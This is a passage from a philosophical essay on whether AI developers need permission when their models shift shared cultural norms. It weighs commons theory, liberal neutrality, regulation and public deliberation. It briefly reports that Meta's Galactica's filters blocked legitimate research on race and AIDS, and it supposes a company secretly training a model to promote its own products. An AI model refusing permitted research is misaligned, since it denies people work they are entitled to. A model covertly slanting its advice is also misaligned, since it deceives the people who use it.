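5. So a developer whose model reshapes the stock on a large scale needs their permission.

Nobody has shown that a model has done this yet, so the conclusion is conditional. Premises 1 and 3 are fairly safe, and the main difficulty is getting from premise 2 to premise 4.

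### Needing a culture and owning one

*Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding* (Hume 2024) gives a good reason to accept premise 1. Hume borrows the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term "hermeneutical resources" for the concepts people use to interpret their lives. People who lack them are less able to understand their own experiences and more likely to be misunderstood. Before the term "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s, a woman whose boss harassed her had a harder time explaining it to others. But people need only some adequate stock of concepts, not necessarily the one they have now, so premise 1 doesn't entitle anyone to have the culture stay as it is.

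Premise 2 can mean that shared culture belongs to everyone jointly, like the kitchen in a shared flat, or that it belongs to nobody, like fish in the open ocean. Flatmates must ask each other before knocking down a kitchen wall, but traditionally anyone could catch the fish. Premise 4 is convincing only if the culture is jointly owned, and language looks more like the fish. People take the words they like, invent others and drop the rest, and nobody thinks they need the other speakers' consent.

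Still, a resource that belongs to nobody may need rules, as overfishing shows. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, described the problem with a pasture open to all. Suppose that one more animal brings its owner a gain of g and does damage of c to the grazing, which n herdsmen share equally. The owner profits from adding it whenever

g > c / n

although the group as a whole loses whenever c is greater than g. With 100 herdsmen, an animal that earns its owner $100 and does $500 of damage costs the owner only $5 of that damage. Every herdsman faces the same calculation, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

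Hardin thought that pollution was the same problem in reverse, because people put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner's share of the damage from untreated waste is smaller than the cost of treating it. A developer may be in a similar position, because measuring and removing a slant in a model's advice costs money, while a Californian company is hardly affected if a norm changes for the worse in Lagos. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", such as taxes and parking fines.

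The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades showing that shared resources often survive without a government taking charge. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), she reports that anonymous people in laboratory experiments take too much from a common resource, but take less once they can talk to one another. She had also watched water companies, city utilities, oil companies and residents in California meet to decide what to do about a groundwater basin they were draining so fast that seawater was getting in. If culture is a commons, permission to change it need not come from a government.

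### Whether culture can run out

Ostrom classified goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others, and by how hard it is to keep people out.

| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resources, such as fisheries and forests | Public goods, such as national defence and knowledge |
| Easy to keep people out | Private goods, such as food and clothing | Toll goods, such as theatres and private clubs |

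Culture, like knowledge, seems to be something one person can use without leaving less for others. A million people can use the word "fair" without using it up, and a language is more likely to die because too few people speak it than because too many do. If so, culture is a poor match for Hardin's pasture, which is ruined by overgrazing.

*Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) is the best-known attempt to apply commons theory to generative AI. It defines commons as resources that one person's use diminishes, but describes digital goods as ones that use does not diminish. Its "digital commons" includes Wikipedia, open-source software, online discussions and the infrastructure that supports them.

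Their worry still holds despite the confusion, because people can spoil a resource without using it up. Clean air is a public good, since breathing it leaves plenty for everyone else, but car exhaust still pollutes it. The question is then what in a culture could deteriorate in the same way.

Variety is one candidate for such a commons. Sourati and colleagues point out that differences in perspective help groups solve problems, and that even small, closed communities produce new differences from their members' lives. They fear that a system everyone shares could prevent such differences from emerging. Studies have found that AI assistance makes people's writing more alike, but how far a whole society's culture has narrowed is unknown.

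Trust could also decline. Huang and Siddarth warn that opponents could discredit a real popular movement by claiming that a machine wrote its messages. They compare text from before generative AI with organic material from before nuclear testing. The tests changed the amount of radioactive carbon in the air, so standard carbon dating doesn't work on later samples. Likewise, researchers who study society through online text may no longer be able to assume that a person wrote it.

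Finally, people may stop adding to the commons. If they get Wikipedia's contents from a chatbot, fewer of them visit the site and fewer become editors. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, reports that human page views on Wikipedia have fallen, while the bandwidth used by AI companies' crawlers on the site has risen by 50%. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, calls the likely result a "dark commons", in which chatbots no longer show the sources of their answers and the people who produce those sources have no contact with their readers.

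These are good reasons to treat parts of culture as a commons that needs upkeep, but none of them applies directly to the couples with the job offer. A model could make careers count for slightly more in people's decisions without changing the variety of opinion, public trust or Wikipedia. Anyone who calls that pollution would have to show that the new norm is worse than the old one.

### What a society owes its successors

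In a 1985 essay on public funding for art, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a way to value a culture without judging its norms. He compared culture to a shared language that can be richer or poorer. He argued that everyone has an interest in a rich culture, including people who never enter a gallery, because it gives them more ways to live and to understand their lives. Dworkin wrote that we should count ourselves "trustees for protecting the richness of our culture" for those who come after us (quoted in Rushton, 2000, *Public Funding of Controversial Art*).

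John Rawls accepted a narrower duty than Dworkin did, to preserve culture for the next generation but not to expand it. Rushton thinks Rawls was more consistent than Dworkin, because a state that promises not to favour any way of life can't easily justify taxing football fans to pay for experimental opera. Hume defends a more modest version of Dworkin's claim. All citizens benefit from living among people who can understand lives unlike their own, and art helps people develop that understanding even though they enjoy it privately. Similarly, a subsidized train carries only its passengers, but people who never take it also get cleaner air.

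The train also illustrates premise 3, because the nurse can't opt out of her colleagues' changed expectations, just as she can't choose the air she breathes.

However, Dworkin's trusteeship gives little support to premise 4. Future generations can't give permission, so trustees have to use their own judgment. They might pay for archives, or for language models trained on languages with few speakers. They would worry about a chatbot that never told the couples they could live apart for two years. They would worry much less about one that mentioned every option and slightly favoured the job. They would also want new ideas to keep arriving, and requiring everyone's permission for a change would block many of those ideas.

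But one of Dworkin's other points is a reason to examine a model's influence early. He thought it made no sense to settle cultural policy by asking what culture people want, because their culture has already shaped their wants. If ten years of using a model had made people more ambitious, their approval of ambition in a survey would be weak evidence that the change was good.

### Kernohan's polluted culture

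In *Liberalism, Equality, and Cultural Oppression*, Kernohan (1998) argues that a liberal state should take a strong role in reforming a culture that treats some people as worth less than others. People work out what is worth pursuing partly from beliefs they absorb from those around them. A woman who grows up among people who think women matter less may build her life on that false belief. She could probably question any one of her background beliefs if she had a reason to, but nobody can question all of them.

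No single joke or film does this damage, so Kernohan treats it as an accumulative harm, like air pollution in Feinberg's account. Levin (2010), in *The Cost of Free Speech*, argues against prosecuting individual speakers by analogy with smog, which a state reduces by regulating the emissions of new cars and fining only drivers who exceed the limit. To remedy the cultural harm, Kernohan proposes an "advocacy strategy", in which the state uses schools and public money to argue for people's equal worth.

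A developer is more like the car manufacturer than the driver, since one design determines what millions of copies will do. Kernohan's argument could therefore be a basis for regulating models, but only for some of their effects. It would cover a model that advised wives more often than husbands to turn down the job, because that would spread the kind of inequality he has in mind, but not one that encouraged both equally to take it. His main remedy is for the state to speak too, which does not require anyone else to get permission before speaking.

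### Authors, preachers and dictionary makers

Much of the culture that people now want to protect came from individuals who reshaped it without permission. Noah Webster wanted Americans to have their own spelling, and his dictionaries helped make "color" standard. Martin Luther published his German New Testament after the pope had excommunicated him, and its language influenced how later generations wrote German. Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) turned many readers against slavery, and the slaveholders who shared her language and religion would not have consented.

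Under Premise 4, the people with the most to lose from moral progress would have had a say in whether it could begin. A majority vote would not have solved the problem, because when John Stuart Mill published *The Subjection of Women* in 1869, most of his countrymen would probably have voted to keep wives subordinate to their husbands.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* distinguishes two readings of this principle. Society may interfere only with conduct that is itself harmful on the first reading, but may also interfere with harmless conduct on the second if doing so prevents harm. A user's single conversation is harmless, so society could restrict it only on the second reading. The choice of reading matters less for a developer, whose one decision produces the whole effect. But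 both readings require a harm, and a change isn't harmful merely because people didn't authorize it.

Mill knew how deeply culture can shape people. Levin notes that in *The Subjection of Women* he described women whose upbringing had kept them from discovering their own preferences. She thinks he would have been sympathetic to Kernohan's idea of cultural oppression. Yet Mill challenged the norms behind that upbringing by publishing a book that anyone could answer.

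In 1979, a British government committee on obscenity, chaired by the philosopher Bernard Williams, gave a related reason for free expression. In a passage Dworkin quotes, the committee rejected Mill's optimism that truth wins in open debate, but agreed with him that nobody knows in advance which moral developments will prove desirable. An office that issued permits for cultural change would need that knowledge.

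It would also have trouble staying neutral. Many liberals hold that a state must not aim to favour one reasonable way of life over another. To approve or reject a model's lean toward careers, officials would have to decide how much a good life depends on work. They could not avoid this judgment by requiring a model with no lean, because no answer to the couples is neutral.

*State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* discusses Charles Larmore's view that Mill based neutral political principles on a controversial ideal of individuality. A family that values obedience to its elders could reasonably say that Mill's rules already favour other families. But the family would be in more danger if people who disagreed with its values controlled an office that issued permits to reshape culture.

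### Whether chatbots are different enough

Defenders of premise 4 can reply that chatbots differ from novels, but they need to point to more than scale. The Bible has also reached billions of readers, and nobody thinks authors should need a licence once they have sold a million copies. A larger audience does make a model's mistakes more harmful, which is a reason for its developer to test it more carefully.

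A better argument is that a few companies supply most of the world's chatbot advice, whereas Stowe had to compete with thousands of other writers, including several who wrote novels defending slavery. Stanger says that the public has "no exit and no voice" in systems where the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and rewrites the rules. This is overstated, because users can switch to a rival or stop using chatbots. But they can't take with them the history their old chatbot has stored, so she proposes letting people move it between companies as they move a phone number. That would make switching easier but add little variety while the leading models have similar leanings. Supporting models trained by different people on different texts would increase variety more directly.

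The privacy of the conversations matters even more, because a chatbot's critics can't see what it tells other people. Anyone could read *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and publish a reply, and many did. Mill's case for tolerating bad opinions relied on others being free to contradict them, so it is weaker when nobody knows there is anything to contradict. With published tests and outside audits of how models lean, critics would at least know what to answer.

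The philosopher Harry Brighouse similarly says that governments must open their real reasons for a policy to citizens' scrutiny. He also asks them to leave little room for reasonable suspicion about their motives. Hume objects that not even a road-building scheme could pass that second test. The first requirement alone would suit a developer well, since a company can explain its choices even if some people will never trust the explanation.

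Designing a model's influence does not set developers apart from preachers, who also design their influence and usually have a much clearer aim. Many of a model's leanings are accidental, which weakens the developer's claim to free expression, because removing a leaning that nobody chose would not suppress anyone's opinion. Users still have an interest in hearing answers that no official has edited. If a company secretly trained its model to promote its own products or politics, the deception would be wrong even if the company had a permit, and whether or not culture is a commons.

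These differences justify duties to measure, disclose and allow competition, but not yet a general requirement to get permission. Such a requirement would endanger speech to prevent an effect that may be tiny. The case for requiring permission would be stronger if researchers found that a model had substantially changed a norm, that people could not avoid the change, and that publicity and competition had failed to correct it. Premise 4 could then be defended in a narrower form, limited to those who can change a common resource in ways that others can't see, escape or answer.

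### Lessons from irrigation systems

Ostrom looked for specific rules that successful fisheries, forests and irrigation systems had in common, but found that the rules varied too much. She instead summarized the more general features that long-lasting systems shared in eight design principles. Michael Cox and two colleagues later analysed over 100 studies, about two thirds of which supported the principles. Three of the principles, as worded in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, help show what governing a shared culture would involve.

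A resource has "clearly defined boundaries" when everyone knows where it ends and which households may use it. An irrigation system can have a list of its farmers, but there is no such list for English or for the norm about partners and jobs, which differs between Lagos and Leeds and between two families on the same street. It is easier to define the members of a school, a town or a small language community, so shared control is more realistic for them than for a whole culture.

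Monitoring fits shared culture better. In Ostrom's successful cases, the people who monitor the resource are users or answer to them, whereas developers now do much of the monitoring of their own models. Huang and Siddarth propose a consortium, funded by the companies or by taxes, that would audit models and track their effects on the commons. Company representatives should not hold all the seats on the body that sets its standards, they argue. The consortium could start measuring models' leanings before anyone settles who owns a culture.

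The hardest principle to meet is collective choice, which requires that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Huang and Siddarth observe that small teams usually decide what a model will filter out. They cite Galactica, a science model from Meta whose filters blocked legitimate research on race and AIDS. One of their proposals is to give people a share in governing a model in return for feedback that improves it. Users who rate the model's answers would gain some influence this way, but the nurse would not, because she has never seen an answer to rate.

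## Who could authorize a developer's influence on shared norms

If a developer needs permission to change shared norms, that permission has to come from someone entitled to act for people like the nurse as well as for the model's users.

### What permission would require

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, asks what people with power over others use it for, how they use it, and whether they have a right to it. Good purposes are not enough, because if one person decides what is good for everyone and nobody can object, the others are not that person's equals and don't control their shared life, even if that person treats them well. Lazar's example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures careful, but Lazar thinks it lacks the authority to govern because Facebook created it on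 its own. On this view, authority has to come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

A developer's influence can need justification even if it doesn't force anyone to do anything. Lazar imagines a virtual city whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. The residents have no laws to obey, but they could still ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible. A developer's influence also differs from that of language and custom, which have always shaped what people want. A company can quickly change how its software treats billions of people, whereas nobody can change a language at will.

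A slight lean toward careers makes nothing impossible, so Lazar's argument applies to it less fully than to the imaginary city. It matters most if a developer's influence turns out to be large, and hard for others to see, escape or answer. Permission for that kind of influence would have to meet four requirements, which follow from Lazar's questions:

1. Whoever gives permission has authority to act for everyone affected, including people who don't use the model.
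2. They decide about the influence itself, and not only about whether the company may operate. Brazil's government favoured the network Globo without deciding that its soap operas should reduce family size.
3. People can find out about the influence, object to it and get a reasoned answer.
4. Someone other than the developer can reverse it.

A decision could meet all four and still be a bad one, since voters can approve a harmful norm.

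### Developers acting alone

In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them toward its own views could have an outsized effect on society. They want Claude to help people reason well and to avoid "a homogenization of views". They also want it to treat its answers as policies, for example by imagining a thousand different people sending the same message. For the couples with the job offer, that would mean choosing an answer that is good for all of them together.

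This is a serious attempt to answer Lazar's question about purposes, but it doesn't give Anthropic the right to decide for the nurse. The company's employees wrote the constitution, with contributions from several Claude models and comments from outside reviewers, and the company decides when to revise it. An article in Lawfare argues that Anthropic overstates the document's legitimacy, and warns against mistaking transparency for it. The legal scholar Yuval Shany doubts that the document is transparent enough. He objects that it explains little about how the text enters Claude's training or where the company's more specific guidelines come from (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). A critic who wanted to challenge a slant in Claude's advice would need to know both.

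OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes them as being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being truthful and open, strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves, and attending to those the model's work affects. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, businesses that build on the model direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. By default, the model should approach questions objectively, though a user can ask it to take a side.

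*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency because it substitutes its own judgment. The same objection applies to a company that privately decides this through its choice of defaults. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new Spec and admits that its models do not yet fully follow it. But anyone who responds depends on OpenAI's willingness to listen.

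Developers are best able to reverse a model's influence on norms, because they can retrain the model faster than a legislature can pass a law. But nobody else can force them to retrain it, and an overseer that the company creates may not help. Stanger recounts that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking on Facebook and rewrote its speech rules without consulting or warning the Oversight Board.

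Customers can put pressure on a developer by leaving, but few will leave over a slant they can't detect. This pressure also comes only from people who use chatbots, though the advice can affect others. For example, a couple may be happy with advice that suits them but leaves their parents without help.

### Asking samples of the public

Both companies have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization founded by Huang and Siddarth, to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The resulting constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own and put more weight on objectivity. An experimental model trained on it was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's version and showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added one principle from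 the project, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the participants came originally from over 50 countries and agreed with the Spec about 80% of the time, and OpenAI changed its guidance on political content in response to the survey. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) concludes that neither company has fully incorporated the results of its public deliberations into its models.

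How much 80% agreement matters depends on what legitimacy is. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats it as a matter of recognition, meaning that people living under a system accept its authority as justified. On that view, broad agreement would be some evidence of legitimacy. But people can agree with a company's rules without agreeing that the company should make them, and they can't accept or reject an influence they don't know about. Neither exercise asked the public to approve a measured effect on norms.

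More recently, Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), many wanted more time for life outside work, which does little to authorize advice that favours careers. But the company asked only its own users, so it did not hear from people like the nurse.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) describes a way to involve more people by having AI agents deliberate on their behalf. This could let the public influence choices that depend on information a company can't share. In a study with 746 people, most preferred to take part themselves, but they preferred the agents to giving their input to a single AI model. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using a single model and taking part directly. Agents told to be wordier or less cooperative had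 more influence. In decisions about norms, agents built on language models may also share the lean that the public is supposed to be judging.

In Taiwan, a sample of citizens had more effect. After a wave of scams using faked videos in 2024, the government recruited 447 demographically representative citizens through a text-message lottery to discuss how online platforms should respond. Stanger reports that many first wanted to force platforms to disclose their algorithms, but support for this fell by 27.5 points once they had weighed the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten backed requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. The government put their concerns into law within months. The citizens had time to think, and a government accountable to voters then decided what to do with their advice.

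### Legislatures and regulators

An elected legislature represents the nurse whether or not she uses a chatbot. Citizens can object in public, challenge a law in court and vote for people who will repeal it. There is also demand for legislation. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI. But the main existing rules on how models may influence people's beliefs were written to address other dangers.

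| Rule | What it covers | Would it reach a slight, unintended lean toward careers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation (applies since February 2025) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Very unlikely |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Assessment of risks from the most capable models, including "harmful manipulation" | Only on a broad reading |
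| US order on federal AI purchases (July 2025) | Ideological judgments that developers intentionally build into models sold to federal agencies | No |
| China's rules on generative AI (in force since August 2023) | Banned content, and a duty to uphold "core socialist values" | Only if officials object to the answers |

The European rules come closest, because their ban does not require an intention to cause harm and the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. But the ban applies only if a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and a half-point push hardly impairs that ability in a couple who are weighing both sides.

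Developers can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic" distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which suggests intent. The Act's definition of systemic risk is wider and includes foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole". The European Commission, which has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026, could therefore argue that the largest developers must investigate gradual effects on norms. It would first need evidence that such effects are serious.

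President Trump's order requires federal agencies to buy language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers of these models may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in the models' answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts. An unintended lean from training data would not break this rule, nor would any lean in a model sold only to the public.

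China's government has decided more openly than any other which values chatbots should promote. Its internet regulator reviews models before release and, according to Stanger, negotiates the real terms privately with a few leading companies. The government can reverse a developer's choices, but it fails Lazar's test of authority because Chinese citizens can't vote it out. Citizens also have little chance to contest what it decides in private.

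None of these governments has authorized a gradual and unintended change in norms, and the absence of a rule against such a change is not a decision to permit it. But in a free society, people may do most things without permission, so a developer breaks no rule by acting before a legislature has considered the matter.

### Permission across borders

No national parliament has authority in every country where a widely used model has influence. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore is mainly concerned with how fast AI should develop, but such an assembly could also consider AI's effects on norms. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring community assemblies and global deliberation into international AI governance, published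 recommendations in July 2026 for the next round of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue lets governments and others exchange views but can't order a developer to change anything.

A global assembly would come closer than any parliament to acting for everyone affected, but representation would be thin. Suppose that it had 1,000 members chosen at random from the whole world. A people that makes up 0.1% of humanity, about eight million, would have one member on average. The chance that it would have none is

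(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A larger assembly or reserved seats would help, though someone would have to decide which groups get them.

The world also probably should not decide together how much a career ought to count in a marriage. A single answer would impose one norm on Lagos and Osaka, even if both were represented. An international agreement would be easier to defend if it covered only procedures, such as how developers measure a model's lean and who can inspect the results, and left each society to decide whether it objects to that lean.

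### Reasons to keep the public or the state out

Some people think that state permission would be more dangerous than a developer's influence. Officials could use it against critics, as the history of broadcasting shows, and AI gives them new ways to do so in secret. Under a June 2026 executive order, American developers can choose to give the government early access to their most capable models, and a classified process determines which models qualify. Stanger sees this as the same kind of centralization as China's private negotiations. The order on federal purchases raises a similar worry. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so the government is taking sides on what counts as neutral.

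A state could also strengthen models' influence on norms by trying to control it. If rival companies' models lean in different directions, their effects partly cancel out, but if a regulator approves one way of advising couples, every model will lean the same way. This is a strong argument against letting officials approve a model's values. It is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to publish measurements of their models' leanings, though such a law would need careful wording because officials could still choose to measure only the leanings they dislike.

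Another objection is that developers don't need public permission because democratic principles don't apply to them directly. Lechterman, in *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor*, describes the traditional view that these principles govern a society's major institutions, which then set the rules for individuals and companies. On this view, a developer should obey the law but doesn't have to make its model promote justice or seek democratic input. A developer that tries to do either may even be taking over responsibilities that belong to the public. Lechterman also presents the reply that models have become so entangled with social and political life that the old division no longer works.

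The traditional view explains well why a company's survey shouldn't be treated as an election. The company chooses the questions and can ignore the answers, and its customers never appointed it to organize a vote. But the view relies on institutions to set the rules. When an American model is used in Nigeria, both countries' institutions may be unable to set them, and the developer still has to choose some default. In that case, asking the people affected is better than not asking, provided that the company doesn't call the result a mandate.

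Others would give experts a larger say, since few voters know how post-training works. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on political science to distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Engel notes that under German constitutional law, private bodies can exercise public powers only with a specific justification, such as superior expertise.

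Engel also describes an experiment in which participants earned money from a tedious task, and a 30% tax on their earnings went to charity. They could pay for some influence over which charity received it. The more influence they could get, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most correctly expected the others to choose charities that they themselves would find acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted influence mainly to get a good result.

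If that is generally true, people might be content to leave a model's defaults to experts who produced good results, but only if they agreed on what a good result is. In the case of the couples, they don't. Machine learning experts can measure how far a model leans and estimate how many decisions the lean changes, but their expertise can't settle how much a woman's promotion should count against her parents' need for help.

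Central banks offer a reasonable compromise. In many countries, elected politicians set an inflation goal and experts decide how to reach it. A legislature could similarly decide which effects on norms developers must investigate and leave the methods to specialists. Those specialists should not depend on the companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body modelled on Wall Street's industry-funded regulator, but Stanger objects that companies would then be holding themselves to account. The tests Hassabis proposes concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception, so they would not cover a lean in family advice.

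### Reducing the influence that needs permission

The less a developer changes norms, and the easier its influence is to see and escape, the more it resembles a novelist, who needs nobody's permission. A developer can limit its influence and make it easier to see and escape without waiting for a legislature.

The most direct way to reduce the model's influence is to balance its answers. If the developer halved the model's average influence on the couples, about 10,000 decisions would change instead of 20,000. No answer is wholly neutral, but the developer can correct obvious one-sidedness, such as an answer that describes the salary in detail but leaves out who would look after the parents.

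User settings have a limited effect on a model's total influence. Askell and colleagues let users adjust many of Claude's defaults, and OpenAI lets them ask for a particular perspective. But if one couple in twenty asked for considerations without a recommendation, and this completely removed the model's influence on them, some 19,000 decisions would still change. Settings protect people who know about the model's lean and care enough to act, so the default determines most of the total effect.

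Variety among models, by contrast, reduces the total effect even if each model keeps its lean. Models vary more on some moral questions than on others. Engel and colleagues tested four leading models on three versions of the trolley problem. All four were more willing than people to divert the trolley with a lever. But Claude was very reluctant to push someone off a bridge or to sacrifice one patient for five, while the other three were quite willing. Competition may therefore dilute models' influence on norms where they disagree, but barely reduce it where they agree. A developer could also add variety within its own model, for example by having it choose at random which option to discuss first, though it shouldn't give couples in the same position opposite advice just to balance the average.

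A developer can't balance a lean that it hasn't measured, and publishing the measurements lets people outside the company object, though it doesn't reduce the push by itself. Developers already do some of this for politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. The company also measures political bias in Claude's answers. A couple's question about a job offer would probably not appear in either figure, since few people would call it political. Yet advice of this kind may change what people expect of one another more than voting advice does, so developers should measure and publish its lean too.
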